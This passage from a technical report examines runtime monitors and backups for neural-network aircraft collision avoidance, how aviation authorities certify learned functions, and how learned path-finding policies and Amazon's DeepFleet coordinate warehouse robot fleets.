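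Consistency checks can catch some sensor errors. Valentin and colleagues adapted a method that GPS receivers use to detect faulty satellite signals. Their network estimates where the corners of a runway appear in an image, and the software looks for an aircraft position that fits all of them. When the team shifted the far end of the runway by 184 metres, no position fitted well, and the errors were clearly distinct from normal results. But if all the corners shift consistently with one another, a wrong position fits perfectly and the check misses the error. Detecting it requires another source of information, such as satellite navigation.

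### Backups in encounters with other aircraft

A backup controller for collision avoidance is harder to design than one that pulls up to avoid terrain, because the right manoeuvre depends on what the intruder does. Under F3269, developers are to rule out operation wherever no backup works, but an aircraft cannot leave an encounter that has already begun, so the monitor has to act while a safe manoeuvre still exists.

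A monitor could use the safe regions that Jeannin and colleagues proved for ACAS X. It would accept the network's advisory only if the intruder is inside that advisory's safe region, and otherwise choose another advisory whose region contains the intruder. This works as long as the intruder keeps its vertical speed constant, as the proof assumes. If no region contains the intruder, the backup can only choose the least risky advisory. It could rank the advisories with the full ACAS X table, but storing the table would take up the memory that the network was meant to save. It could instead use the hand-written rules of TCAS, which already run on existing equipment but have known weaknesses.

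An override can also disrupt coordination with the other aircraft. Suppose the network advises a climb and the ownship sends the intruder a "do not climb" message, so the intruder descends. If the monitor then switches to a backup that descends, both aircraft are descending, as they were at Überlingen. To prevent this, the monitor could check each advisory before the ownship sends its message. Alternatively, the backup could be allowed to strengthen the climb but not reverse it, though this may rule out the only manoeuvre that would still work. A coordinated reversal needs a new message and enough time for the other aircraft to respond.

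If both aircraft carry monitors, the monitors' overrides can also conflict. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) describes a version of Simplex for several agents and states that ensuring safety across independently operating controllers is substantially harder than ensuring it for one.

In 2017, the US Air Force's research laboratory flight-tested a successor to Auto GCAS that also avoids other aircraft. Wetsig reports that the system could not enter service without a suitable encrypted data link. The fighters need the link to share their positions, speeds and altitudes so that their automatic manoeuvres do not conflict.

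## Certifying a learned function in aviation

Simulations, proofs and monitors can help bring a new collision avoidance system into service only if aviation authorities accept them as evidence. The authorities designed their rules for software that people write line by line, and they are still working out how to treat software produced by training.

### From performance standard to installed equipment

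A collision avoidance system needs an industry standard before any manufacturer can sell it. Committees at RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe bring together regulators, manufacturers, aircraft operators, and pilots' and air traffic controllers' unions. They usually publish standards jointly so that equipment from different countries works together. Each standard specifies the conditions in which the system must work, the performance it must reach, and the tests that demonstrate this performance. Katz and colleagues explain that it also contains the avoidance logic, as pseudocode for TCAS II and as code in the Julia programming language for ACAS X.

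During development, the design team reports simulated collision risk and alert rates to the committees, and other groups often evaluate the system independently. Once the committees agree, the aviation authorities take over:

- For the equipment, the FAA issues a technical standard order. It adopts the industry standard, with some changes, as the requirement for each manufacturer's units. Europe has an equivalent.
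- For the installation, an advisory circular lists the necessary equipment and tests. A manufacturer that complies receives a certificate for a specific aircraft type.
- For operation, further guidance covers training and procedures. Pilots have to put a resolution advisory ahead of a controller's instruction, which the Russian crew at Überlingen did not do. Controllers have to stop giving separation instructions once they know that an aircraft is responding to an advisory.

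The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) publishes matching international rules in Annex 10 to its founding convention, and member states follow them unless they announce an exemption. ICAO requires a collision avoidance system on aircraft with more than 19 seats or a weight above 5,700 kg, while the US rule covers turbine-powered aircraft with more than 30 seats or a take-off weight above 15,000 kg.

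| System | Industry standard | FAA equipment order | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TCAS II version 7.1 | DO-185B | TSO-C119e | In service |
| ACAS Xa and Xo | DO-385A | TSO-C219 | No certified commercial product in early 2026 |
| ACAS Xu | DO-386 | TSO-C211a | Order signed in February 2026 |
| ACAS Xr | Draft | TSO-C211b planned | In development |

These steps can take years even after the logic is finished. The FAA (2026) reported in a March status report that DO-386 was completed in December 2020 and that the order referring to it was signed in February 2026.

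Oversight continues after installation. TCAS and ACAS X broadcast a short report each time they issue a resolution advisory, and authorities collect these reports to look for faults in the logic, the procedures or the training.

### Approving a table instead of rules

ACAS X was already hard to assess through this process before anyone proposed a neural network for it. Committee members could read a TCAS rule and ask the reason for it, but nobody can give a separate reason for any one of the millions of numbers in the ACAS X table, because each depends on the motion model, the costs and all the states that may follow. The committees therefore had to judge the table mainly by its results in simulated encounters and in flight. Katz and colleagues call the change a significant step towards regulatory acceptance of more complex decision-making systems.

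The table also made the logic easier to implement and update. Manufacturers had to translate the TCAS rules into their own code, but with ACAS X they program a lookup and load a shared table. To update the logic, they load a new table. According to EUROCAE (2023), the European version of the ACAS Xa standard describes the algorithms generally enough that manufacturers can use different programming languages and hardware, as long as the output is as intended.

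This arrangement would not automatically carry over to neural networks. If every manufacturer trained its own network to imitate the table, each network would have its own errors, and the authorities would have to assess each network separately. The committees could avoid this by publishing a single set of weights as part of the standard, just as they now publish a single table.

ACAS X is also a weaker precedent for machine learning than it may appear, because its table comes from dynamic programming. The same model and costs always give the same table, whereas training a network adds a source of error that the committees did not have to consider. The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* nonetheless describes ACAS X as using risk models "developed through machine learning".

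### ACAS Xr and the response to the Washington collision

ACAS Xr is the version of ACAS X for helicopters, such as the one involved in the January 2025 collision. RTCA's committee has finished the Xa, Xo, Xu and sXu versions and is still working on Xr, according to its page *SC-147, Traffic Alert & Collision Avoidance System (TCAS)*. EUROCAE asked for comments on the draft by 4 May 2026 (Unmanned Airspace, 2026). In a June status report, the FAA (2026) still listed the US standard without a number, along with plans for an equipment order and an installation circular.

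Katz and colleagues see the collision as evidence that ACAS Xr is needed. But the aircraft collided well below the height at which TCAS stops issuing resolution advisories, so a helicopter system would have helped only if it could give useful advice that close to the ground.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Airspace Location and Enhanced Risk Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), or ALERT Act, has separate sections on the altitude below which ACAS Xa stays silent, on upgrades to ACAS Xa, and on systems for rotorcraft. The first section would require the FAA to study whether it can lower that altitude. Davis (2026), in *Side-by-Side Comparison of Aviation Safety Bills*, matches this section to a recommendation by the US accident investigators. The study would have to consider false alerts, which are the main argument against lowering the altitude.

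The section on upgrades would have had a much larger effect. It would require aircraft that must now carry TCAS to switch to ACAS Xa, according to a summary by the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2026). Airlines would then have to buy a system that no manufacturer had certified by early 2026.

On 7 December 2026, leaders of four congressional committees announced a final text that combines the House bill with the Senate's ROTOR Act. *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements* (Walsh, 2026) reports that the text calls for an FAA plan to advance ACAS X. The text's main equipment requirement concerns ADS-B, a system in which aircraft broadcast their satellite-derived positions. Aircraft that already have to broadcast ("ADS-B Out") would also have to receive other aircraft's broadcasts ("ADS-B In") by the end of 2031. Both chambers still have to pass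 the text, and the president has to sign it.

ADS-B In can show pilots traffic they have not seen, but it does not choose a manoeuvre. Walsh (2026) reports in *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* that the pilots' union ALPA wants ADS-B In built into the flight deck with visible and audible alerts. The final text requires integrated systems on larger aircraft, but none of these measures depends on a neural network.

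### Assurance levels

The authorities ask for more evidence when a failure could do more harm. Under ARP4754B, the industry guideline for developing aircraft systems, engineers work out what would happen if a function failed. The worst effect determines the design assurance level (DAL). DO-178C, the corresponding standard for software, sets the work required at each level. This includes measuring structural coverage, which is how much of the code the tests have run.

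| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Coverage required |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Catastrophic: usually the loss of the aircraft | Each condition in a decision affects the result on its own |
| B | Hazardous: a large loss of safety margin, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Each decision goes both ways |
| C | Major: a significant loss of safety margin or much more work for the crew | Each statement runs |
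| D | Minor: a slight loss of safety margin or slightly more work | None |
| E | No effect on safety | None |

A collision avoidance system can fail by giving no warning or by giving wrong advice. If it gives no warning, the other two layers of separation still protect the aircraft in most cases. Wrong advice is worse because it can cause a collision between aircraft that would have missed each other. Christensen and colleagues warn that an incorrect ACAS X advisory could lead to a catastrophic emergency. That severity suggests level A or B for the software that selects advisories. The case for level A is stronger if an autopilot flies the manoeuvre, since no pilot can then reject it.

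### Full coverage from a single test

The toy controller from the first section shows why DO-178C's methods reveal little about a trained network. Here is a hand-written rule for nearby intruders, followed by the code that runs the network:

```
HAND-WRITTEN RULE
  if h > 0:  advise "descend"
  else:      advise "climb"

NETWORK
  for each unit:
      total = constant + sum of (weight × input)
      if total > 0:  output = total
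      else:          output = 0
  for each advisory:
      score = constant + sum of (weight × unit output)
  advise whichever has the highest score
```

Suppose engineers run one test, with the intruder 200 feet above. The test never reaches the last line of the hand-written rule. A coverage tool reports the untested line, and the engineers add a test with the intruder below. If a programmer had typed "descend" in both lines by mistake, the new test would expose the error.

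In the network, the first test already runs every line. It also takes both branches of the "if", because the total is 2 for one unit and −2 for the other, so the coverage tool shows no untested lines or branches.

Now suppose training had given one weight the wrong sign, so that "descend" scores 6 + v instead of 6 − v:

| Intruder | No advisory | Climb | Descend, as intended | Descend, wrong sign | Advice with the wrong sign |
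| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 ft above | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 | Descend (correct) |
| 200 ft below | 2 | 6 | 4 | 8 | Descend (towards the intruder) |

The faulty network passes the test with full coverage, yet it advises a descent towards an intruder below. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that, for networks in general, a single test case can give 100 percent coverage because every input exercises all the units to some degree.

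Tracing code to requirements is similarly difficult. The network's code can be traced only to a requirement to "calculate weighted sums", and the same code would run a network that recognises runways. The behaviour depends on the weights, but thousands of them together produce the scores, so no single weight implements a particular requirement.

A stricter measure could count the combinations of active and inactive units that the tests produce, but even a small network has far too many combinations to test them all. It is more useful to measure how much of the input space the tests cover, or to prove a property for all of it. Code coverage has a similar weakness for the ACAS X table, since one lookup can run all the lookup code without reading most of the stored numbers.

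### The European framework

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) chose to write general guidance before approving its first applications. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) sorts AI systems into four levels by the role they leave to people. The examples in the table's last column are illustrations.

| Level | Role of the AI system | Example |
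| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information with no link to decisions | Sorting recorded advisories for later study |
| 1 | Supports a person's decisions | Advising a pilot to climb |
| 2 | Acts automatically under human oversight | Flying the climb while a pilot can override it |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | Avoiding traffic on a drone that nobody is steering |

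The levels of human involvement are separate from the software assurance levels. A network that only advises a pilot is at level 1 for human involvement, but its software could still need assurance level B.

The core of the framework is learning assurance, the planned work of finding and correcting errors in the training process. Conventional development follows a V shape. Engineers go down one side from requirements to code, then up the other as they check each stage against what it was supposed to achieve. EASA adds a second V for the data and the training, which turns the process into a W. For a collision avoidance network, the work might run as follows:

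1. Engineers write the requirements and define the operational design domain. For example, the network has to give the table's advisory in every grid state.
2. They collect the data and check that they are accurate, complete and representative.
3. They train the network and record how they produced each version, so that an auditor can trace it back to its data.
4. They test the trained network against its requirements, using independent data, and estimate how much worse it might perform on new inputs.
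5. They convert the network for the aircraft's computer and show that the conversion has not degraded its behaviour.
6. They check the converted version and test it as part of the whole system.

The fifth step matters because engineers usually train a network on powerful computers, using software that an aircraft cannot run. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that differences between the training environment and the aircraft's can introduce subtle errors. If the aircraft's computer later changes in any way, engineers have to analyze again what needs rechecking.

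EASA also expects explanations suited to each audience. Developers and certifiers need enough insight to find the cause of an error, while a pilot needs to understand the advice in time to use it, which may be only a few seconds for a resolution advisory. If engineers cannot fully explain how a model works, EASA expects additional safety measures to cover the remaining risk.

All this is still guidance. Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper, from March 2024, covers levels 1 and 2, and EASA describes its objectives as usable but not yet definitive. In the meantime, EASA can apply them to individual projects by setting special certification conditions. EASA also notes in the paper that aviation's high safety standards are leading some applicants to return to AI built on explicit rules and knowledge.

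Bezzecchi and colleagues reported in 2025 that EASA would at first exclude applications whose learned parts contain any software or hardware at level A or B. It would also require developers to train the models by supervised learning before installation. A collision avoidance network at level A or B would therefore be ineligible. They attributed the policy to limited operating experience with machine learning and a lack of accepted assurance methods.

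### Two consultations without a published outcome

EASA has begun to turn the guidance into rules. On 10 November 2025, it published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. The notice responds to the EU AI Act, whose requirements for high-risk systems apply to aviation through aviation law. It sets out a general framework, and Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second notice in 2026 would apply that framework to the rules for each area of aviation.

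On 3 June 2026, EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, the last planned under its current AI roadmap. It is the first issue to cover reinforcement learning, AI based on symbols and logic, and level 3 "advanced automation", which EASA says could include operations where the responsible person is remote or absent. The consultation closed on 12 August.

By early December 2026, neither consultation had led to a published final text. EASA's website still labelled the concept paper "Proposed Issue 3". The "comment-response document" beside it is the form for submitting comments, not a summary of them. EASA's September conference paper lists NPA 2025-07 as a proposal, reports no outcome, and does not mention the second notice.

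A developer can therefore use Issue 02 to plan a supervised network at assurance level C. For a collision avoidance controller trained by reinforcement learning, the only guidance is a draft that EASA may still change.

### The industry standard for machine learning

Regulators usually rely on industry standards for the detailed work. Since 2019, a joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International, an engineering standards body, has been writing one for machine learning. EUROCAE calls it ED-324, and SAE calls it ARP6983. Gabreau and colleagues followed the draft in their assurance case for a Safety Net.

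The committee had planned to publish ED-324 in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the page for the committee's European half, still listed it as a draft in December, with a target date of 31 December 2026. A first SAE ballot in 2025 had drawn about 1,800 comments, and EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited more that August. A second ballot was due in March 2026.

The first issue will be narrow. The committee's presentation to the FAA, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gives these limits for the draft:

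- It covers supervised learning only, and the model may not change once it is in use.
- It stops at level C for aircraft. Developers may not use it if their hazard assessment gives a higher level.
- It applies to crewed and uncrewed aircraft and to air traffic management.
- It leaves out information security and human factors.

The draft treats the trained model and the processing of its input data as a single "machine learning constituent". Conventional standards still apply to the rest of the system. This lets developers trace requirements to the constituent as a whole, even though nobody can trace them to individual weights.

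The first issue of the standard will not cover reinforcement learning. The committee is preparing a separate report on what the standard lacks for controllers trained this way, with a target date of 30 June 2027. A second issue would then cover more techniques. EASA's guidance on reinforcement learning could therefore be final before industry has a detailed standard for meeting it.

### The FAA's case-by-case approach

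The FAA is learning from individual applications before it writes general rules. Its roadmap keeps existing safety requirements and methods wherever they are adequate. It treats AI as a tool whose designer is responsible for its behaviour, and avoids describing it as if it were a crew member.

The FAA's roadmap separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in operation, from "learning" AI, which continues to adapt. The FAA plans to approve learned systems first. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* quotes the FAA's warning that a learning system may adapt in a way that "degrades performance". In collision avoidance, adaptation would also undermine most of the safety evidence, because the version in the air would no longer be the one engineers had tested in millions of encounters. Two aircraft that had adapted differently also might not coordinate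 as expected.

A controller trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator and then frozen counts as learned AI under the FAA's definition, which depends on whether the controller still changes in flight rather than on how it was trained. It would fall within the FAA's initial scope but outside that of the draft industry standard.

For a new kind of function, the applicant and the FAA agree on the necessary evidence in an "issue paper". Collins Aerospace used this process for a neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. The company described the network's design, operational design domain, data, training, and performance tests. The FAA then approved an issue paper that sets out how the network can comply with several equipment orders.

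Like the ACAS X networks, Collins's network replaces a conventional algorithm that needs too much computation. But a poor altitude recommendation does little harm, and the pilot has time to reject it. Collins and the FAA chose the function for that reason and classified it at level D.

The FAA has published little general guidance since the roadmap. Unmanned Airspace reported that the agency planned to issue a policy statement in late 2024 asking applicants to disclose any use of AI early in a project. On 28 September 2026, the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* page listed no draft policies. A June 2026 research report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, names collision avoidance as a promising use but says it is still uncertain how to certify such systems. The report covers work that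 ended in September 2024 and does not set policy.

### What proofs and monitors count for

Developers of conventional software can replace some tests with mathematical proof under DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C. No equivalent rule covers neural networks yet. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA is exploring formal methods and runtime monitors as acceptable means of compliance.

| Document | Highest level for a learned function | Formal proof | Runtime monitor |
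| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EASA concept paper | C, under the policy reported in 2025 | Under study | Under study |
| Draft ED-324/ARP6983 | C | Does not raise the limit | Does not raise the limit |
| FAA roadmap and issue papers | No fixed limit, but D so far | Decided for each project | Decided for each project |
| ASTM F3269 | Depends on the trusted parts around it | Not required for the complex function | Central to the safety argument |

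The draft industry standard bases the limit on the hazard assessment, which estimates how much harm a failure would do. Proving that the network meets a property does not change that estimate.

ASTM F3269 is more permissive because its safety argument rests on the trusted parts around the network. It is uncertain whether EASA would accept that argument for a collision avoidance network. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that EASA does not allow a lower assurance level simply because a learned component is part of a larger system. A developer might still get credit for an independent monitor, but would have to agree this with EASA.

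The reliability of a proof also depends on the verifier that produced it. If developers rely on a tool's output without checking it, authorities expect them to qualify the tool, meaning to show that it is reliable enough for its job. Competition organisers have found bugs in neural network verifiers, which would be a serious obstacle to qualifying them. Verifiers that write out their proofs could help, because developers might then need to qualify only the small program that checks the proofs.

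EASA's initial limit would make a Safety Net ineligible at level A or B because it contains a trained network, even though engineers know its output for every input it can receive. The decision diagrams of Boniol and colleagues reproduce the same kind of table without any training, so they could presumably be certified as conventional software. This is a strong practical reason to prefer them for compressing a finished table.

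### The highest level so far

The Collins network at level D is the most critical learned function for which the FAA is known to have approved a means of compliance. That approval was an agreement on the evidence and does not by itself certify an installed product. In 2025, Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA to issue its first formal approvals by the end of that year, but EASA's September 2026 conference paper does not name any.

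Christensen and colleagues cite studies that go one level further, showing machine learning to be compatible with conventional assurance up to level C, including one of a network that recognises runway signs. They conclude that standard verification methods are insufficient above that level. A network that selects resolution advisories would probably need level A or B, and neither EASA nor the draft industry standard yet offers a way to certify a learned function at those levels.

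## How warehouse robot fleets are coordinated and where learning enters

Warehouse fleet software controls every robot on the floor, whereas an aircraft avoidance system controls only the aircraft that carries it. The fleet software can therefore plan the robots' movements together and remove most conflicts before any robot moves. Conventional software can already coordinate the robots without collisions, and most learned models are designed to make the fleet faster rather than safer.

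### Multi-agent path finding

Researchers call the planning problem multi-agent path finding (MAPF). Stern, Sturtevant and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Agent Pathfinding*, set out its standard terms. The floor is a graph whose vertices are the places a robot can occupy. Time advances in steps, and in each step a robot either waits or moves to a neighbouring vertex. If π₁[x] is the position of robot 1 after x steps, most planners forbid two kinds of conflict:

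- Vertex conflict: two robots are in the same place at the same time, so π₁[x] = π₂[x].
- Swapping conflict: two robots exchange places along an edge, so π₁[x+1] = π₂[x] and π₂[x+1] = π₁[x].

In the basic problem, each robot has one goal, and the plan ends when every robot has reached its goal. In the lifelong form, which is closer to how a warehouse operates, each robot gets a new goal when it reaches its current one. The objective is then to maximise throughput, the number of goals the fleet reaches per step.

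Three robots on a floor of six cells are enough to produce both conflicts:

```
a  b  c
d  e  f
```

Robot 1 has to go from a to c, robot 2 from c to a, and robot 3 from e to b. If each takes its shortest path, all three enter b in the first step, which is a vertex conflict. If robots 2 and 3 instead wait for one step, robot 1 is in b and robot 2 is still in c. These two then have a swapping conflict, because each one's next move is into the cell the other occupies.

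The difficulty of planning grows quickly with fleet size. On a grid, each robot has up to five options per step (four moves and waiting), so ten robots have nearly 10 million joint options. Finding the best plan is NP-hard, so large fleets use methods that find a good but not necessarily optimal plan.

### Reserving cells in time

One such method plans the robots one after another and keeps a list of reservations, each for one cell at one step. A later robot may use only what is still free, and the planner rejects any move that would swap two robots. Planning robot 1 first, then 2, then 3 gives this timetable:

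| Step | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Robot 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | a | c | e |
| 1 | b | f | e |
| 2 | c | e | b |
| 3 | c | d | b |
| 4 | c | a | b |

No row of the table contains the same cell twice, and no two robots swap cells. The plan is free of collisions because the planner rejects any reservation that would cause one.

The order of planning matters, however. If robot 3 is planned first, it reserves b from step 1 onwards. The other five cells then form a single-file line from a round to c, and robots 1 and 2 cannot pass each other, so the planner finds no solution, although one exists.

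### Planning one step at a time

Priority inheritance with backtracking (PIBT) plans only the next step for each robot, which makes it fast enough for very large fleets. Robots choose in order of priority, each taking the unclaimed neighbouring cell closest to its goal, or waiting if that is better. If a lower-priority robot is in the way, it temporarily inherits the higher priority and must choose its own move immediately to clear the cell.

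With priorities in the order 1, 2, 3, the example runs as follows:

1. Robot 1 takes b. Every other move would take robots 2 and 3 further from their goals, so they wait.
2. Robot 1's best cell is now c, where robot 2 is waiting. Robot 2 inherits the priority. It cannot move to b, because that would be a swap, so it moves to f. Robot 3 enters b as robot 1 leaves.
3. Robot 2 drives through e and d to a, which takes three more steps.

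The fleet finishes after five steps instead of four. If a shelf had blocked f, robot 2 would have had nowhere to go and would have stayed in c. Robot 1 would then have had to try another move, which is the backtracking in the method's name.

*Loosely Synchronized Rule-Based Planning for Multi-Agent Path Finding with Asynchronous Actions* (2024) explains why no robot waits forever. The robot with the highest priority always reaches its goal eventually and then drops to the lowest priority, so every robot eventually has the highest priority. This guarantee requires every cell to lie on a loop, because in a dead-end aisle a robot may be unable to move out of another's way.

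PIBT also gives up plan quality for speed. *Anytime Single-Step MAPF Planning with Anytime PIBT* (2025) reports that its plans can be arbitrarily bad because the highest-priority robot takes its best move even if that delays all the others.

### When a robot is late

A correct plan can still lead to a collision if a robot falls behind. In the timetable above, robot 3 enters b at step 2, just as robot 1 is due to leave it. If robot 1 stays in b for one extra step, perhaps because a wheel has slipped, and robot 3 keeps to the timetable, robot 3 will hit robot 1.

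One remedy is to build slack into the plan. Stern and colleagues describe k-robust plans, which stay free of conflicts even if robots are up to k steps late. For k = 1, a robot may enter a cell only after the cell has been empty for a full step. Under this rule, robot 3 enters b at step 3, robot 2 enters e at step 4, and the plan takes six steps.

Another remedy is to keep the plan's order but ignore its timing. Robot 3 enters b only after robot 1 has reported leaving it, and robot 2 enters e only after robot 3 has left. If robot 1 is one step late, so are the other two, and all three finish after five steps without colliding. This adds less delay than slack, but it relies on accurate position reports.

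Turning causes a similar problem on every trip. A drive unit must rotate before it can leave a cell sideways, so it may still be there when the next robot arrives. *Scalable Iterative Multi-Agent Path Finding under Turn Constraints* (2026) points out that this breaks PIBT's assumption that a robot told to clear a cell will have left by the next step, and proposes a modified algorithm. Many research results, including some of the strongest below, come from simulated robots that never need to turn.

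### Learned path finding policies

A learned policy replaces some or all of this planning with a neural network. In a decentralised policy, every robot runs the same network on information about its own surroundings. Researchers train the network by imitation learning, in which it learns to copy the moves of a conventional planner, or by reinforcement learning.

*PRIMAL* (2018) combined the two. Each robot received a 10 × 10 view of nearby obstacles, robots and goals, and the direction and distance to its own goal. In early versions, robots learned to reach their goals but then blocked others, so the researchers added a penalty for standing in another robot's way. In a large world without obstacles, PRIMAL brought up to 1,024 robots to their goals with near-perfect success. In a small world full of obstacles, its performance began to drop with more than 8 robots, while a conventional planner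 could handle 64. Its successor, *PRIMAL2* (2020), handled lifelong tasks and taught robots shared conventions for narrow corridors, which raised throughput in larger teams by about 10 percent.

Networks trained this way still produced conflicting moves. *Work Smarter Not Harder* (2024) found that imitation on a larger scale left significant problems with collisions in the next step. Passing the network's preferences through PIBT, which chose a compatible set of moves, solved these problems.

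The newest policies handle far larger fleets, but all of them still depend on something else to resolve conflicts:

| Policy | Training | Main result | What happens to conflicting moves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PRIMAL, 2018 | Both | Near-perfect success with 1,024 robots, no obstacles | Robot stays still |
| LC-MAPF, May 2026 | Imitation | 93.8% success with 192 robots on a warehouse map | Simulator makes robots wait |
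| PRIMAL3, August 2026 | Both | 95% success with 10,000 robots | PIBT chooses compatible moves |
| Choe's policy, October 2026 | Reinforcement | 42.3 goals per step with 10,000 robots in a warehouse | Simulator cancels the moves |

Vyaltsev, Sagirova and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Communicate Locally for Large-Scale Multi-Agent Pathfinding*, developed LC-MAPF, in which neighbouring robots exchange four rounds of messages before each move. Successful runs with 192 robots averaged about 1,175 collisions between proposed moves in at most 128 steps, or more than nine per step. The simulator turned each collision into a wait. In a real warehouse, a separate component would have to do this without fail.

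Performance also depends on the messages. When the team replaced half of them with random noise, on another set of maps with 64 robots, success fell from 98 to 77 percent and collisions rose from 219 to 821 per run.

In *PRIMAL3*, He, Duhan and colleagues (2026) train a network with a strong conventional planner, which takes over whenever the network ranks no move clearly above the others. In operation, PIBT makes the final choice, giving priority to the robots that have waited longest. If the network's top-ranked move for a robot is impossible, PIBT tries the second-ranked one.

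A run in these tests succeeds only if every robot reaches its goal in time, which is a demanding standard for a large fleet. If robots fail independently, a 95 percent success rate with 10,000 robots means that about one robot in 195,000 fails. The strongest earlier learned policy succeeded in 25 percent of runs at that size, which means that about one robot in 7,200 failed. PRIMAL3 also completed single runs with 50,000 and 100,000 robots.

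Conventional planners remain stronger on difficult maps. He and colleagues report that PRIMAL3's success rate fell to about 50 percent with 128 robots in a small maze, where the best search-based planners still did well. But those planners had up to 30 seconds to prepare each plan, while a fleet that keeps receiving new tasks needs new moves continually.

Speed is where the learned policies have the clearest advantage. Choe (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding with Shared Spatial Fields*, trained a network with fewer than 40,000 parameters on small maps with at most 140 robots. The network scores every location on the floor once per step, and all robots share the result. On a warehouse map with 10,000 robots:

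| Method | Goals per step | Computing time per step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PIBT | 19.1 | 7 ms |
| WPPL, a conventional planner that refines PIBT's plans | 42.8 | 1,809 ms |
| Choe's policy | 42.3 | 8 ms |

The policy matches the slow planner and runs almost as fast as PIBT. Each robot completes a task about every 236 steps instead of every 524. Part of the gain seems to come from traffic rules that nobody programmed. When the policy looked four steps ahead instead of one, robots in narrow passages turned back less often, and traffic through one passage ran almost entirely in one direction.

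Throughput fell abruptly on extremely crowded maps. Choe suspects that too many robots chose incompatible moves, which the simulator cancelled. The robots stayed apart but made little progress.

None of these figures measures safety on a real warehouse floor. A failed run usually means that some robots did not reach their destinations, and the simulators do not allow robots to touch.

### DeepFleet's forecasts

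Amazon trained its DeepFleet models on the positions, goals and interactions of hundreds of thousands of real robots. In *DEEPFLEET*, the technical paper of August 2025, the team compares four designs:

- The robot-centric model predicts each robot's next action from its recent history and its surroundings: the 30 nearest robots, 100 nearest floor markers and 100 nearest objects.
- The robot-floor model combines each robot's history with a view of the whole floor.
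- The image-floor model treats the floor as a series of images, with one pixel per location.
- The graph-floor model represents the floor as a graph and passes information between connected locations.

Each model forecast 60 seconds of movement for seven days of data from seven floors that the team had left out of training.

| Model | Parameters | Training data | Position error | Congestion error |
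| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robot-centric | 97 million | 5 million robot-hours | 8.7 m | 3.4% |
| Robot-floor | 840 million | 700,000 robot-hours | 16.1 m | 9.6% |
| Image-floor | 900 million | 3 million robot-hours | 25.0 m | 186.6% |
| Graph-floor | 13 million | 2 million robot-hours | 10.8 m | 14.2% |

The position error is the average distance between the predicted and real paths after the software has aligned their timing as well as possible, so it partly forgives a robot that is in the right place too early or too late. The congestion error concerns the share of travel time that robots lose to each other:

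delay = (actual travel time − travel time without interference) / actual travel time

If trips take 100 seconds and would take 80 on an empty floor, the delay is 20 percent of trip time. With a 3.4 percent error, the forecast would be about 19.3 or 20.7 percent, and with the image-floor model's error, it would be about 57 percent.

The two models built around local interactions did best for their size. The robot-centric model had the lowest error on most measures, although the robot-floor model better predicted when robots load and unload. The graph-floor model came fairly close with a small fraction of the parameters. The Amazon team concludes that giving every robot a full view of the floor uses parameters inefficiently, because effects can spread from neighbour to neighbour. This is plausible because a distant jam delays a robot only through the queue that builds up between them. But the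 four models also differed in size and training data, which the team acknowledges makes a direct comparison difficult.

These forecasts are useful for predicting congestion but far too coarse for preventing contact, because their average position error of almost nine metres is many robot lengths. Even within the forecast, a conventional program keeps the robots apart, not the robot-centric network. The program reserves the locations each predicted move needs, and a robot waits if another has already reserved them.

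### The claim of 10 percent faster travel

In July 2025, Amazon announced that DeepFleet would coordinate robots across its network and improve their travel time by 10 percent. This is Amazon's best-known figure for the model, but it does not come from the paper. The company had just deployed its millionth robot and was using robots in more than 300 facilities. Digital Commerce 360 (2025) quoted the head of Amazon Robotics, who compared DeepFleet to an "intelligent traffic management system" for a city.

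The paper appeared a month later. It covers only forecasting and gives no travel times, so the 10 percent figure could be a measurement from early use, a simulation result or a target.

AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, has since said, in the present tense, that DeepFleet coordinates thousands of drive units and cuts travel time by the same 10 percent, which suggests that some version is in use. No published measurement appears to show how many sites use it, which decisions it makes, or what Amazon compared it with.

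### Which software prevents contact

A fleet can benefit from learned models without relying on them for safety if engineers separate the decisions into layers. A typical arrangement looks like this:

| Layer | Decision | Possible role of learning | Likely result of a bad decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks | Which robot fetches which pod | Proposing assignments | Longer trips |
| Routes | Which aisles to use, and who goes first | Forecasting congestion, proposing routes or priorities | Queues, perhaps deadlock |
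| Traffic control | Whether a robot may enter the next cell | Usually none | Collision between robots |
| Onboard control | When to brake or stop | Usually none in the stopping function | Collision with a robot or person |

If a learned model wrongly forecasts that an aisle will be clear and sends 20 robots into it, the traffic control layer still prevents any two of them from occupying the same cell at once, so the robots queue and orders are late.

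Several research systems follow this pattern. *Learning-guided Prioritized Planning for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Warehouse Automation* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to guide a conventional planner, which still produces the paths. PRIMAL3 leaves the final choice of moves to PIBT, an arrangement researchers call a shield. The onboard stop is a separate protection and must meet machinery safety standards where people may be present.

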